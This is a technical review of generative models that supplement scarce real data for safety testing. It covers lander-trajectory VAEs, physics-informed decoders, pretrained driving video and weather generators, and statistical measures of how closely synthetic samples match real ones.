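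To check the physics, the team recalculated each synthetic landing from its thruster commands and measured the difference between the two versions. With 25 real landings, the average difference in height was 1.95 m for the mutual-information VAE and 5.08 m for the plain VAE, and the average differences in horizontal position were 1.27 m and 3.20 m. The plain VAE's paths also had visible kinks.

The synthetic landings also became more varied, but they still varied much less than the real ones. With 25 real landings, the mutual-information VAE reproduced 51, 59 and 47 percent of the real variance along the three principal axes, while the plain VAE reproduced 24 to 27 percent. With 1,000 real landings, the two models were about equal, at 73 to 93 percent.

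### Effect on the trained controller

Ballentine and colleagues then trained controllers on the synthetic landings using imitation and offline reinforcement learning. Imitation copies the thruster commands in the data. Offline reinforcement learning also estimates which commands lead to better landings, and improves on the copied behaviour using only the existing data. The table gives the average miss over 200 test landings, measured as before.

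| Training data | Imitation | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 real landings | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| 25 real and 1,000 simulated landings, mixed | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Plain VAE, 25 real landings | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Mutual-information VAE, 25 real landings | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 real landings | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Plain VAE, 1,000 real landings | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Mutual-information VAE, 1,000 real landings | 4.0 | 3.8 |

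With 25 real landings, the mutual-information VAE roughly halved the distance by which landings missed the target, under both imitation and reinforcement learning. The team reports that its controllers also had the highest success rate, with success defined as touching down within 4 m of the target, nearly upright and at low speed. The plain VAE helped with imitation but not with reinforcement learning. Mixing simulated landings directly with real ones ruined the controller, but the same simulated landings were useful when passed through a generator with separate decoders.

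Synthetic landings still could not replace real ones. The best controller from 25 real landings missed by 2.7 times as much as the one from 1,000 real landings. With 1,000 real landings, training on them directly worked slightly better than training on either generator's output.

The average miss also doesn't show how often the lander crashes, which an engineer may need to know. The imitation controller trained on the mutual-information VAE's landings had an average miss of 10.2 with a standard deviation of 21.2. A miss can't be negative, so a standard deviation twice the mean implies that most landings were close to the target and a few went very wrong. The controller trained on the plain VAE's landings missed by more on average, but its standard deviation was only 11.7.

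The results are probably somewhat optimistic for every dataset, because the team kept the version of each controller that earned the highest reward in a test environment. Engineers with only 25 real landings would not have such an environment. The team also trained each controller with a single random seed, and another draw of 25 landings could change the ranking of methods with similar results.

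### Keeping the learned part from overriding the physics

The split loss allows a generator to leave its shared variables unused for real samples. The loss penalizes information equally in the shared and private variables, so the private variables could encode a whole recording, including the part that the physics explains. The shared variables would then mainly encode simulated samples. Engineers who put an equation inside the decoder face the same problem.

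Koune and Cicirello (2025), in *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder*, studied this problem in the monitoring of bridges and other structures. Their decoder adds two parts:

x = f(z_x) + g(z_c, z_y) + noise

The function f is a physics model, and z_x contains its physical inputs, such as the position of a load on a beam. The neural network g covers effects that the physics model leaves out, with z_c for surroundings such as temperature and z_y for damage. Reconstruction error depends only on the sum of f and g, so if a beam sags by 12 mm, 10 mm from f and 2 mm from g fit as well as 3 mm and 9 mm. When the researchers moved the load on a test beam, the neural network accounted for most of the change, even though the physics model can represent the load's position.

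The remedy is to train two small networks to predict extra measurements of temperature and damage from z_c and z_y, which keeps the relevant information in those variables. During training, the encoder normally uses a signal from the decoder to improve the reconstruction. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of this signal for z_c and z_y only, so the encoder learns to remove from them anything that helps to rebuild x but does not help to predict temperature or damage. The physics model then has to explain as much of x as it can.

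The method requires measuring the extra quantities for every training sample. The physical inputs also absorb some effects of temperature and damage, so the estimates of those inputs may be inaccurate. The researchers tested the method only on simulated structures. For hazards, the extra measurements could be the humidity or the wind at a nearby weather station. But random gusts have no separate label, and the reversal layer might remove the disturbances that the Worcester private variables are meant to capture.

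Koune and Cicirello also describe a test that would suit the Worcester generators. For each group of latent variables, they train a small model to predict the true causes of a sample, such as the load's position, and measure its accuracy. If the division has worked, the private variables should predict the disturbances well and the starting heights badly. The test requires data with known causes, so it can't use real recordings. It could use the "real" hazards in the Worcester studies, because they come from a simulation whose starting heights and noise are known. None of those studies reports such a test, so the only evidence that the two groups learn different things is the quality of the output.

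## Adapting large pretrained models to rare conditions

The generators described so far start from a few recordings and some equations. Engineers can also adapt a large model already trained on abundant data of another kind, such as ordinary video, to the rare condition. A model trained on millions of clips of water, streets and headlights may be able to generate video of a flooded street at night even if no test car has filmed one.

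Such a model would be useful for road testing because some crashes are very rare. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that American drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles and that only 0.064 percent of crashes involve a tree, which works out to about one collision with a tree every 840 million miles. Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis, reports in *The Waymo World Model* that it has driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles.

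### From ordinary video to a chosen condition

Developers adapt a general model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns how scenes look and move from a very large and varied dataset. NVIDIA trained its Cosmos video model, a diffusion model, on tens of millions of clips. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued the training on 3.6 million driving clips, about 20,000 hours. To control the generated video, they then drew the lanes, signs and cars of a recorded drive as a simple moving diagram and trained an extra branch of the network to make the video match it. They kept the main network fixed during this stage, which used only 750 hours of labelled driving.

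A text prompt controls details that the diagram does not specify, such as the weather. A language model rewrote the description of each recorded clip for seven conditions, including rain, snow, fog and night, and the generator made a video of the same road in each condition. The lane labels stay correct in all seven videos if the generator follows the diagram.

In a diffusion model the prompt acts on the predicted noise. Most image generators run the network with and without the prompt at every step, and exaggerate the difference:

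ε̂ = ε(x) + w(ε(x, c) − ε(x))

Here x is the noisy image, c is the prompt, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and w is the guidance scale. If the estimate for one pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 10 gives 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2.

A large guidance weight w makes the output follow the prompt closely, but it also changes how often each version of the condition appears. The guided model draws roughly from a distribution proportional to p(x) p(c|x)ʷ, where p(x) is the probability of an image and p(c|x) is the probability that the image has the caption c. Suppose 80 percent of foggy images show light fog and 20 percent show dense fog, and captions mention the fog in 50 percent of the light-fog images and 90 percent of the dense-fog images. Dense fog then appears in 31 percent of the images made from the prompt "fog" when w = 1, and in 99 percent when w = 10.

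When a prompt isn't enough, developers fine-tune the model by continuing its training on examples of what they want it to generate. Waymo had to do this because its cars rely on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and ordinary video contains no lidar data.

Pretraining mostly teaches a model how things look and move, such as how spray hangs behind a truck or how headlights glare in fog. It can't supply records of the conditions at a particular place. A video model might produce convincing smoke in the drone's valley without any information about which slope the smoke usually collects on, how thick it gets, or how many days of the season it blocks the pass.

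### Generated video for road tests

Waymo built its generator on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that produces interactive 3D environments. Engineers control the generator with text, the layout of the road and its traffic, or the actions of the simulated car. Waymo's examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, a drive out of a fire, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The generator can also convert a dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo calls the output highly realistic, but its announcement includes no measurement of how closely the output matches real drives and no count of unusable videos.

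The British company Wayve has published slightly more. Its *GAIA-2* (2025) takes weather, time of day, country, lane layout, the car's own motion and the positions of other road users as inputs. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. Wayve says that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests fivefold and that tests on it closely mirror real driving results. Without the starting rate, the fivefold cut could mean a fall from 50 percent to 10 or from 5 percent to 1. The company is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to establish whether such models are valid for safety evaluation. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) lists both GAIA-3 and Waymo's model as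 closed-source, so outside researchers can't easily test their validity themselves.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator that uses a version of Cosmos trained on about 21,000 additional hours of driving from 15 countries. NVIDIA released its code and weights. The simulator runs in a closed loop, so the driving system's actions affect the video it receives next. A conventional simulator tracks the positions of the cars and draws them as a diagram. The generator uses this diagram, a text prompt, a starting image and its own earlier frames to produce the next few frames of video. The driving system then responds, and the conventional simulator updates the positions.

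The NVIDIA team ran a standard lane detector on the generated video to check that the lanes matched the diagram. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of the diagram's lanes it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.828 out of 1. This score is hard to judge because the team compared it with earlier stages of its own model and didn't report the detector's score on the real clips. It also doesn't measure whether the rain looks realistic.

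Quality declined over time, as it does in a VRNN that takes its own output as input. One measure of distance from real video was 96 in the first five seconds of a run and 268 between seconds 15 and 20, even after a different training schedule had reduced the later figure from 409. The four-camera version also generates 16 frames at a time, about half a second at 30 frames per second, and the simulated car cannot change its path until the next batch. At 20 m/s, it travels more than 10 m before it can react to anything new, which matters in a test of sudden hazards.

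The model needed extra training to handle very unusual objects. When the team painted one into the starting image, the diagram did not include it, and the conflicting inputs caused visual errors. To fix this, the team trained a variant on diagrams with moving objects deleted at random, so that it learned to keep an object moving plausibly even when the diagram did not show its position.

Other developers have built similar systems. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) feeds generated video to the carmaker's own driving software. *ZYT-World* (2026) generates rain, fog and snow, but presents its weather examples as representative pictures, not a statistical evaluation.

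The best evidence that generated weather resembles real weather comes from training other models on it. Ren and colleagues trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with or without added data, and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. The table gives its F1 score when 2,000 clips were added.

| Training data | All test clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
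| With simple image filters for rain, fog and night | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| With generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Generated clips improved the score in real rain by about a tenth, and simple filters achieved half of that gain. When the team had 20,000 real clips, generated clips raised the score in fog by only 2.4 percent. An automatic filter discarded 3 percent of the generated videos for faults such as vanishing objects. A detector may learn something useful from rain that is too light for a safety test.

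### Driving systems on generated scenery

*DeepRoad* (2018), an early test of driving software on generated weather, used a GAN to add heavy snow and rain to driving scenes. The test required a driving network to behave as it had in the original scene. That requirement is doubtful for snow, because careful drivers steer and brake differently in it.

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) considered only conditions that change the view without changing the correct steering, which excluded snow and rain. They found 52 such conditions and ran tests with nine, including sunny, night and dust storm. A physics simulator moved the car, and a generative model repainted each camera image before the driving system received it. The team needed no new recordings because the diffusion models were pretrained.

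The team compared three ways of repainting. Instruction editing changes the whole image following a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement adds a second step that lightly reworks the whole image, guided by the edges in the original, so that the road and its surroundings fit together.

Any of these can bend the road or add a junction, so the correct steering for the original image would be wrong for the new one. A validator therefore marks the road in both images and discards the new one if the two roads match by less than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check the validator, the team showed 108 pairs of images to people, who agreed with each other on 87. Of the 51 pairs that the validator had accepted, people judged that the road had changed in 3, or 6 percent. (The team reports 3 percent because it divides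 by all 87.) Of the 36 it had rejected, people judged 16 acceptable.

Diffusion took one to two seconds per image, so the team trained a smaller network for each condition and method on 2,000 of the diffusion model's images. The smaller networks took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run from 15.7 to 16.0 minutes.

The team tested four lane-keeping systems in 108 runs and counted 600 failures (collisions or lane departures). The table breaks down the failures by method, with 36 runs per method. The last column gives the range of a VAE's reconstruction error on the images, which the team used to measure how far the images are from the driving systems' training images.

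| Method | Images the validator rejected | Failures | Distance from training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 411 | 0.074–0.218 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 | 0.067–0.078 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 | 0.070–0.082 |

Instruction editing caused two thirds of the failures, and human raters also found its images the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the lack of realism misled the driving systems, or that the images were further from the training data. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

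The number of failures also depended on the condition. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes caused 69 failures, desert, autumn and winter scenes caused 168, and dust storm, forest and night scenes caused 363. The first group was close to the training images and had no weather that makes driving harder, so some of the failures probably come from the look of generated images in general. Those failures are faults in the driving system only if a real camera can produce images that differ from the training images in the same way.

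The simulator's built-in conditions exposed only 31 failures, but these are totals, so a larger number of runs with generated scenery may explain part of the gap. In a second simulator, with city traffic, a more advanced driving system ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles in the generated scenery, and did neither in the original scenery. That system also uses lidar, which the generator left unchanged. A real dust storm would degrade the lidar too, so in this respect the test was too easy. None of the runs were repeated on a real road, so nobody knows how many of the failures would happen there. Systems retrained on the generated images failed 35 percent less often, on average, in the simulator's own conditions.

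### Wind for aircraft, drones and ships

A planner that routes a drone or ship needs numerical wind data, which a weather generator can supply directly. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, is a diffusion model trained on 40 years of global weather data, reconstructed from observations using a numerical model. It takes the two latest states of the atmosphere, generates the state 12 hours later, and repeats this until the forecast covers 15 days. Different random numbers give different forecasts, which together form an ensemble. In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast beat the leading European ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time.

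GenCast's grid points are a quarter of a degree apart, about 28 km at the equator. The drone in the earlier example flies 10 km in 1,250 seconds, so its route fits between two grid points, and about 35 such flights fit between two time steps. A set of GenCast forecasts could show which days are windy, but every point on the route would have nearly the same wind. A ship that travels at 20 knots covers about 890 km a day and crosses about 32 grid cells, so the resolution is adequate for an ocean passage. GenCast gives the wind near the surface but not wave heights, which must come from a separate wave model.

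Other generators add detail to a coarse forecast. NVIDIA's CorrDiff refines weather over Taiwan from a 25 km grid to a 2 km grid. One network predicts the average fine-scale weather for each coarse input, and a diffusion model adds the variation that the average leaves out, which a VAE trained on squared error also tends to lose. CorrDiff was trained on the output of a regional weather simulator, so it inherits any errors in that simulator. The drone's route would cross five of the 2 km cells, which are still too large to capture the eddies behind a ridge. A team with 25 local wind recordings would have to use them to model all wind patterns smaller than 2 km.

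### Comparison with small, physics-guided generators

Baresi and colleagues showed that a team adapting a pretrained model may need very little data of its own, but this is only because someone has already collected an enormous archive of similar data. Such archives exist for street scenes and weather but not for threat fields such as smoke in a valley, where there is no pretrained alternative to the split VRNN. In principle, a hybrid could use a weather generator to supply the wind over a valley and a small model to learn how the smoke responds.

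Physical consistency is easier to check in the small models, because engineers know which equation the samples should satisfy and can measure the violation. People may judge generated traffic by eye instead. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, warn that scenarios can look realistic and still break the limits of vehicle dynamics, such as how abruptly a car can change its sideways acceleration. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) also questions whether generated video responds correctly when the car's actions change.

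Keeping a physics simulator in the loop, as Baresi and colleagues and NVIDIA do, solves part of this problem. But in NVIDIA's design the text prompt goes to the video generator, not the simulator, so a prompt for snow whitens the road without making it slippery unless an engineer also lowers the friction in the simulator.

The probability of a generated scene is the hardest thing to obtain from a prompted generator. A generated tornado, for example, does not indicate how often a robotaxi will meet one. The guidance scale distorts the frequencies, as in the fog example, and so does the training data. The NVIDIA team deliberately gave extra weight to rare weather, construction zones and pedestrians when it trained OmniDreams. This is sensible for generating hard cases, but it means that the frequencies in the output do not reflect how common those cases are. According to Stanford HAI's *The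 World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, no existing benchmark is adequate for evaluating such models for safety-critical use.

A physical setting can restore part of the link. Song and colleagues describe foggy test images computed with Koschmieder's law, which gives the brightness of an object seen through fog:

L = L₀e^(−kd) + L_f(1 − e^(−kd))

L₀ is the object's own brightness, L_f is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and k is the fog's density. With k = 0.04 per metre, a car 50 m ahead keeps e^(−2), or 14 percent, of its contrast. Contrast falls to 5 percent, a common definition of the limit of visibility, at 75 m. Testers can use a nearby airport's visibility records to weight each fog density by how often it occurs. The word "foggy" in a prompt doesn't specify a density. *GSRAIN* (2026) similarly adds rain at three calibrated intensities to 3D reconstructions of real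 streets to test a driving system.

Training a small generator only on representative recordings targets the true frequency of each condition, but the resulting estimates are imprecise. If 3 of 25 recordings show smoke across the pass, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Weather ensembles do better because forecasters can check them against what happened. If 5 of 50 forecasts predict wind above 15 m/s over a route, the wind should exceed that speed on about one in ten such occasions, and forecasters can test this against decades of records. The check is weakest for the worst storms, since a 40-year record contains only about four once-a-decade storms.

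## How similarity to the real data is judged

A team that has trained a generator on 25 recordings of smoke can compare its synthetic samples only with those recordings. The samples may look unrealistic, leave out some hazards, get the frequencies wrong, break known equations or merely repeat the recordings. Every measure in common use misses at least one of these faults, so careful studies combine several. In *Synthetic Flight Data Generation Using Generative Models*, for example, Aly and Sharpanskykh (2026) scored synthetic airline records on statistical similarity, fidelity, diversity and usefulness for predicting delays.

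### Moments along principal axes

The Worcester group relies mainly on four moments, the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. A threat-field sample contains 40,000 numbers, too many to compare one by one, so the group first uses principal component analysis to reduce each sample to three numbers. This method finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These principal axes are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis.

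A hazard with one bump shows why a few axes can be enough. If the bump's height is h, the field is 1 + h at the centre and 1 + 0.368h two kilometres away. If the heights have a variance of 4, the two readings have variances of 4 and 0.54. On a plot of one reading against the other, every hazard lies on the same straight line. The variance along the first principal axis, which follows this line, is 4.54, and the variance along the second is zero. One coordinate therefore describes the hazard as well as the two readings did.

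Moments along the leading axes reveal when a generator produces too little variety. A scatter plot of the same coordinates makes this easy to see. In Bapat and colleagues' *Case Studies*, the plotted samples from collapsed GANs form dense clumps. Plots can also reveal structure that the mean and variance hide. For example, if half the samples lie at −1 and half at 1, their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, as for a standard normal distribution, but the plot shows two clusters.

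Both methods ignore all but the first three axes. A narrow jet of wind through a gap in a ridge, or the sharp edge of a plume, adds little to the total variance and may not appear on those axes. VAEs tend to smooth away such details, which a planner may depend on.

### The split VRNN's results, axis by axis

In the threat-field study, Bapat and colleagues compared the generated hazards with the pool of 500 from which they had drawn the training samples. The table gives the mean on the first axis and the variances, in millions, on all three.

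| Data | Mean, axis 1 | Variance, axis 1 | Variance, axis 2 | Variance, axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of 500 | −2,681 | 0.238 | 2.498 | 2.153 |
| Split VRNN, 25 recordings | −2,935 | 0.850 | 2.938 | 2.375 |
| Plain VRNN, 25 recordings | 3,168 | 0.930 | 4.840 | 2.412 |
| Split VRNN, 50 recordings | −2,622 | 0.821 | 3.091 | 2.402 |
| Plain VRNN, 50 recordings | −2,953 | 0.292 | 4.302 | 2.490 |

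With 25 recordings, the split VRNN was closer to the pool than the plain VRNN on every axis, but by less than the team's verdict in its favour suggests. On the first axis, its variance was 3.6 times the pool's, and the plain VRNN's was 3.9 times. On the third axis, the two were nearly equal. They differed clearly only on the second axis, where the split VRNN's variance was 1.2 times the pool's and the plain VRNN's was 1.9 times.

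With 50 recordings, the plain VRNN matched the pool's variance much better on the first axis, where its variance was 1.2 times the pool's and the split VRNN's was 3.4 times. The split VRNN was closer on the other two axes. Which model was closer overall depends on how you combine the axes. Total variance over the three axes was 29 percent too high for the split VRNN and 45 percent too high for the plain VRNN. But if each axis counts equally, the plain VRNN was off by a typical factor of 1.35 and the split VRNN by 1.68. The split VRNN's excess variance on the first axis hardly changed between 25 and 50 recordings, so an unlucky draw of training hazards probably did not cause it.

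The first axis has the smallest variance of the three in the pool, whereas a first principal axis should have the largest. The calculation probably skipped the usual step of subtracting the average sample. The first axis would then point roughly towards the average hazard, and a sample's coordinate on it would measure the hazard's overall strength. If so, the strength of the pool's hazards has a standard deviation of 18 percent of its mean. The figure for the split VRNN's hazards is 31 percent when it is trained on 25 recordings and 35 percent when it is trained on 50, so a planner would face too many unusually weak or strong hazards. The plain VRNN trained on 50 recordings matches the pool's 18 percent.

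The sign of one mean is also odd. With 25 recordings, the plain VRNN has a positive mean on the first axis, while the pool and the split VRNN have negative means. If all three datasets used the same axis, the plain VRNN's threat would be mostly negative, which any map would show. More likely, the sign differs because a principal axis has no preferred direction, so software may return it pointing either way. In *Case Studies*, the first mean for the wind problem is 152.0 for the training routes and −154.5 for the plain VAE's routes, which is nearly the same size with the opposite sign.

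Such flips suggest that the team computed the axes separately for each dataset. If so, the tables show how much each dataset varies along its own axes but not whether the two sets of axes match. Smoke that drifts only north and south could then produce the same table as smoke that drifts only east and west. Engineers can avoid this by computing the axes once, from the real data, and using them for both datasets.

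Higher moments, such as kurtosis, matter for rare hazards. On the third axis, the pool has a kurtosis of 3.05, close to the normal distribution's 3. With 25 recordings, the split VRNN's kurtosis is 1.83 and the plain VRNN's is 1.40. A uniform distribution, which has no tails, has a kurtosis of 1.8, so both generators largely lost the extremes on this axis. With 50 recordings, the split VRNN's kurtosis is 1.54 and the plain VRNN's is 1.97.

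### The missing reference set

All these comparisons depend on the pool of 500 hazards, and a user with 25 real samples has no such pool. The variance of a small sample is itself uncertain. For n samples from a normal distribution, its standard error, as a fraction of the true variance, is

√(2 / (n − 1))

A variance estimated from n normally distributed samples has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)). This is 29 percent with 25 samples, 20 percent with 50 and 6 percent with 500, and reaching 10 percent takes about 200. The error is larger for data with heavier tails. The least-exposure routes with λ = 5 had a kurtosis of 7.5 on the first axis, which gives an error of about 51 percent with 25 samples.

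For normally distributed data, the 95 percent interval for a variance estimated from 25 samples runs from 0.61 to 1.94 times the estimate. A team that compared a generator's variance with this interval would almost always notice the split VRNN's excess on the first axis, but would notice the plain VRNN's excess on the second axis only about half the time. The second-axis excess is the main difference between the two generators, so a team choosing between them for scarce data would often miss it.

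The team's 25 recordings are also the training set. If the same recordings serve as the reference, a generator that copies them gets the best possible score. Holding back five recordings for the comparison removes this advantage, but a variance estimated from five samples has an error of 71 percent. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The team trains five generators, each on 20 recordings, and compares each with the five recordings left out of its training, so every recording serves as a reference once. However, the result describes how well the training method works with 20 recordings, while the team's final generator is a different one, trained on all 25.

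### Distances between whole distributions

Bapat and colleagues describe similarity as a small KL divergence or a small Wasserstein distance, but they report neither for their samples. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance between paired synthetic and real samples, using the pairing that makes this average smallest. When each sample is a single number, one sorts both sets, pairs the values in order and averages the gaps. For example, if real fires peak at 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9 and generated fires peak at 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, only the last pair differs, by 3, so the distance is 3/5 = 0.6. If the largest generated fire had reached 8, the distance would be 0.2.

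A generator whose fires were all 0.6 too weak would also score 0.6, although it would still produce severe fires. The distance combines different kinds of error into one number, so engineers need a plot to see where the generated fires differ from the real ones.

The Wasserstein distance needs far too much data to compare whole maps. The distance between two sets of n samples from the same distribution shrinks to zero as n grows, but with d independent variables it shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/d). The Worcester threat fields depend on at least sixteen random numbers, so halving the distance would take about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many samples. With 25 recordings, even a perfect generator would appear far from the real data.

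The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) copes better with many variables. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a measure of how alike two samples are, such as exp(−|x − y|² / 2s²). The kernel is 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for samples that lie many multiples of s apart. The discrepancy is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are real samples, y and y′ are synthetic ones, and E is an average over pairs. If the two sets come from the same distribution, real samples are as similar to synthetic ones as samples within each set are to each other, so the terms cancel.

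The result depends on the kernel width s. For the two sets of fires, MMD² is 0.079 when s = 1 and 0.031 when s = 3, counting each sample's pairing with itself. If the largest generated fire peaked at 20 instead of 6, MMD² with s = 1 would be 0.080, because 6 and 20 are both so far from 9 that the kernel gives them nearly the same value. With a narrow kernel, MMD² shows that something is missing but hardly changes with how far off the generated values are. With a very wide kernel, it mainly reflects differences in the mean.

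A permutation test checks whether the MMD between the real and synthetic data is larger than chance would explain. The team mixes 25 real and 25 synthetic samples, then splits the mixture at random into two groups of 25 and recalculates the MMD, repeating the split and calculation perhaps a thousand times. If the original MMD exceeds 95 percent of the recalculated values, the two sets probably differ. The false alarm rate is about 5 percent even for small sets, provided the generator was not trained on the real samples in the test. Passing is only weak evidence of similarity, however, because a test with 25 samples per set can detect only large differences.

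### A classifier as the judge

Engineers can also train a classifier to tell real samples from synthetic ones, as in the TimeVAE comparison and the tests with 10, 25 and 50 sequences. The classifier can use any difference it learns to recognise, so nobody has to decide in advance which features matter.

A classifier trained to tell real maps from synthetic ones can use any difference between them, which makes its accuracy hard to interpret. It may identify every synthetic map by a faint speckle that would never affect a route, or fail to detect that the synthetic maps lack severe fires because few real maps contain them. An accuracy near 50 percent can mean that the generator is good or that the classifier is poor.

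Small datasets also make the result unreliable. Suppose a team has 25 real recordings, trains the classifier on 15 of them, and tests it on the other ten mixed with ten synthetic samples. Random guessing would get 14 or more of the 20 right about 6 percent of the time, so even 70 percent accuracy doesn't clearly show that the real and synthetic data differ.

A simpler version needs no training. The team takes equal numbers of real and synthetic samples, labels each one as real or synthetic to match its nearest neighbour, and counts how often the label is correct. About half should be correct if the distributions match. A share near 100 percent means the two sets occupy different regions. A share near zero suggests copying, because the nearest neighbour of each recording is then its own synthetic copy.

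### Separate scores for realism and coverage

A single distance between the real and synthetic data can't show whether a generator produces unrealistic samples or leaves out real ones, so researchers use two scores. Fidelity measures how realistic the synthetic samples are, and coverage, or diversity, measures how much of the real distribution they represent.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed a widely used pair. Draw a ball around every real sample, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Then, for M synthetic samples,

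Density = (1 / kM) × the sum, over all synthetic samples, of the number of balls each one lies in

Coverage = the share of balls that contain at least one synthetic sample

Density and coverage were introduced partly because the older scores, precision and recall, failed to show that two identical distributions match. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) report scores for two sets of 10,000 draws from the same 32-dimensional normal distribution. Precision was 0.77 and recall 0.78, where a perfect score is 1. Density and coverage were both 0.96.

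Coverage is least reliable for extreme samples, which matter most in a safety test. Extreme samples lie far from their neighbours, so their balls are large and mild samples can cover them. In the example of the five fires, with k = 1, the fire that peaks at 9 has its nearest neighbour at 5, so its ball has a radius of 4 and reaches from 5 to 13. A generated fire that peaks at 6 lies inside this ball. The generator whose fires peak at 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 gets a coverage of 1 although it never produces a severe fire.

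Density has a similar weakness. Salvy and colleagues describe a generator of small photographs that had a density of 2.47, although an ideal generator should score about 1. Of the 50,000 balls, 48,373 contained no synthetic images, while the balls around four odd photographs, including a camouflaged cat and a horse that seems to have two legs, each contained more than 10,000 synthetic images. When the researchers limited the size of the balls, the score fell to 0.00.

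### The dispute over these scores

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argued that every existing fidelity and diversity score is flawed. They tested six pairs of scores on simple cases with a known right answer, such as a generator that drops nine of ten clusters. Of the fourteen tests that checked whether a score measures what it should, density passed eight and coverage five. In some high-dimensional cases, density reached about 200 for samples that were worse than ones that scored 1.

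Räisä and colleagues report two findings relevant to hazard data. First, every score failed when two distributions differed strongly in one variable but matched in many others. A generator might get the wind wrong only at the ridge the drone has to cross, and the scores would miss the error because the rest of the map was right. Second, the size of the dataset affected every score, in many cases even at around 10,000 samples. They conclude that no current score can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms, but that scores can be used cautiously to rank generators, preferably several at once.

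Räisä and colleagues defend artificial tests, which may not resemble real data, by arguing that a score that fails in simple cases is unlikely to succeed in complex ones. They accept that a score can be useful without being perfect, but insist that users must know where it fails.

Salvy and colleagues proposed clipped density and clipped coverage as replacements. They capped each sample's contribution so that a few odd samples cannot mask many bad ones, and calibrated the scores so that 0.4 means the set is as good as one with 40 percent good samples and 60 percent bad ones. The best generators they tested reached about 0.4 on two image collections with 50,000 and 70,000 images, and 1.0 on one with 14 million. A generator of chest X-rays scored 0.06 for fidelity and 0.03 for coverage, which would rule it out even without comparing it to another generator.

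Clipped density passed nine of the fourteen tests of purpose, and clipped coverage passed seven, or eight if one accepts the researchers' objection to one criterion. This is an improvement, but both still failed the tests that vary the size of the dataset. Salvy and colleagues report that the scores' standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, and drops below 0.01 at 50,000 samples. If the same rule held down to 25 samples, the standard deviation could be as large as 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make the score useless.

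Clipped coverage also keeps the large balls around isolated samples. In a test on photographs, it did fall when the real set contained trucks and the synthetic set had none, even though at most about 25 of the 20,000 images showed trucks. But 25 trucks are enough to be one another's neighbours, whereas a rare kind of hazard appears once or not at all in a set of 25 recordings.

*GICDM* (2026) reports a further problem with high-dimensional data, where some samples become hubs, meaning that they are near neighbours of a great many others. Generated hubs cover many real samples at once and inflate the coverage score, while realistic samples in other regions receive no credit. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) describes an older, less popular approach that replaces separate fidelity and coverage scores with a curve of the trade-off between them, which retains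 more information. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) describes a ratio that can be calculated at any point in the data. It is near 0 where the generator produces samples that do not occur in reality, and near 2 where it leaves out real samples. The ratio would help a test team identify which hazards to distrust, but estimating it point by point takes more data than estimating a single score.

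All these scores also need a sensible way to measure the distance between samples. For photographs, researchers usually compute it from the outputs of a large pretrained image network. There is no standard network of this kind for smoke or wind. If maps are compared cell by cell, a plume that has moved two kilometres can be further from the original than a map with no plume.

### Checks for copying

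A generator that returns its training samples with slight changes matches their moments and has high density and full coverage. Salvy and colleagues therefore treat copying as a separate question that needs its own measures. Bapat and colleagues judged from plots of three coordinates that the VRNNs' samples were close but not identical to the hazards in the pool. Two quite different maps can look close in such plots, so the plots can neither prove nor rule out copying.

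A better check compares two sets of distances, both measured on the full samples. The first set is the distance from each recording to the nearest other recording, and the second is the distance from each synthetic sample to the nearest recording. The two sets should be similar if the generator makes new samples from the same distribution. If recordings typically lie 40 units from their nearest neighbour and synthetic samples lie only 5 units from theirs, the generator is almost certainly copying.

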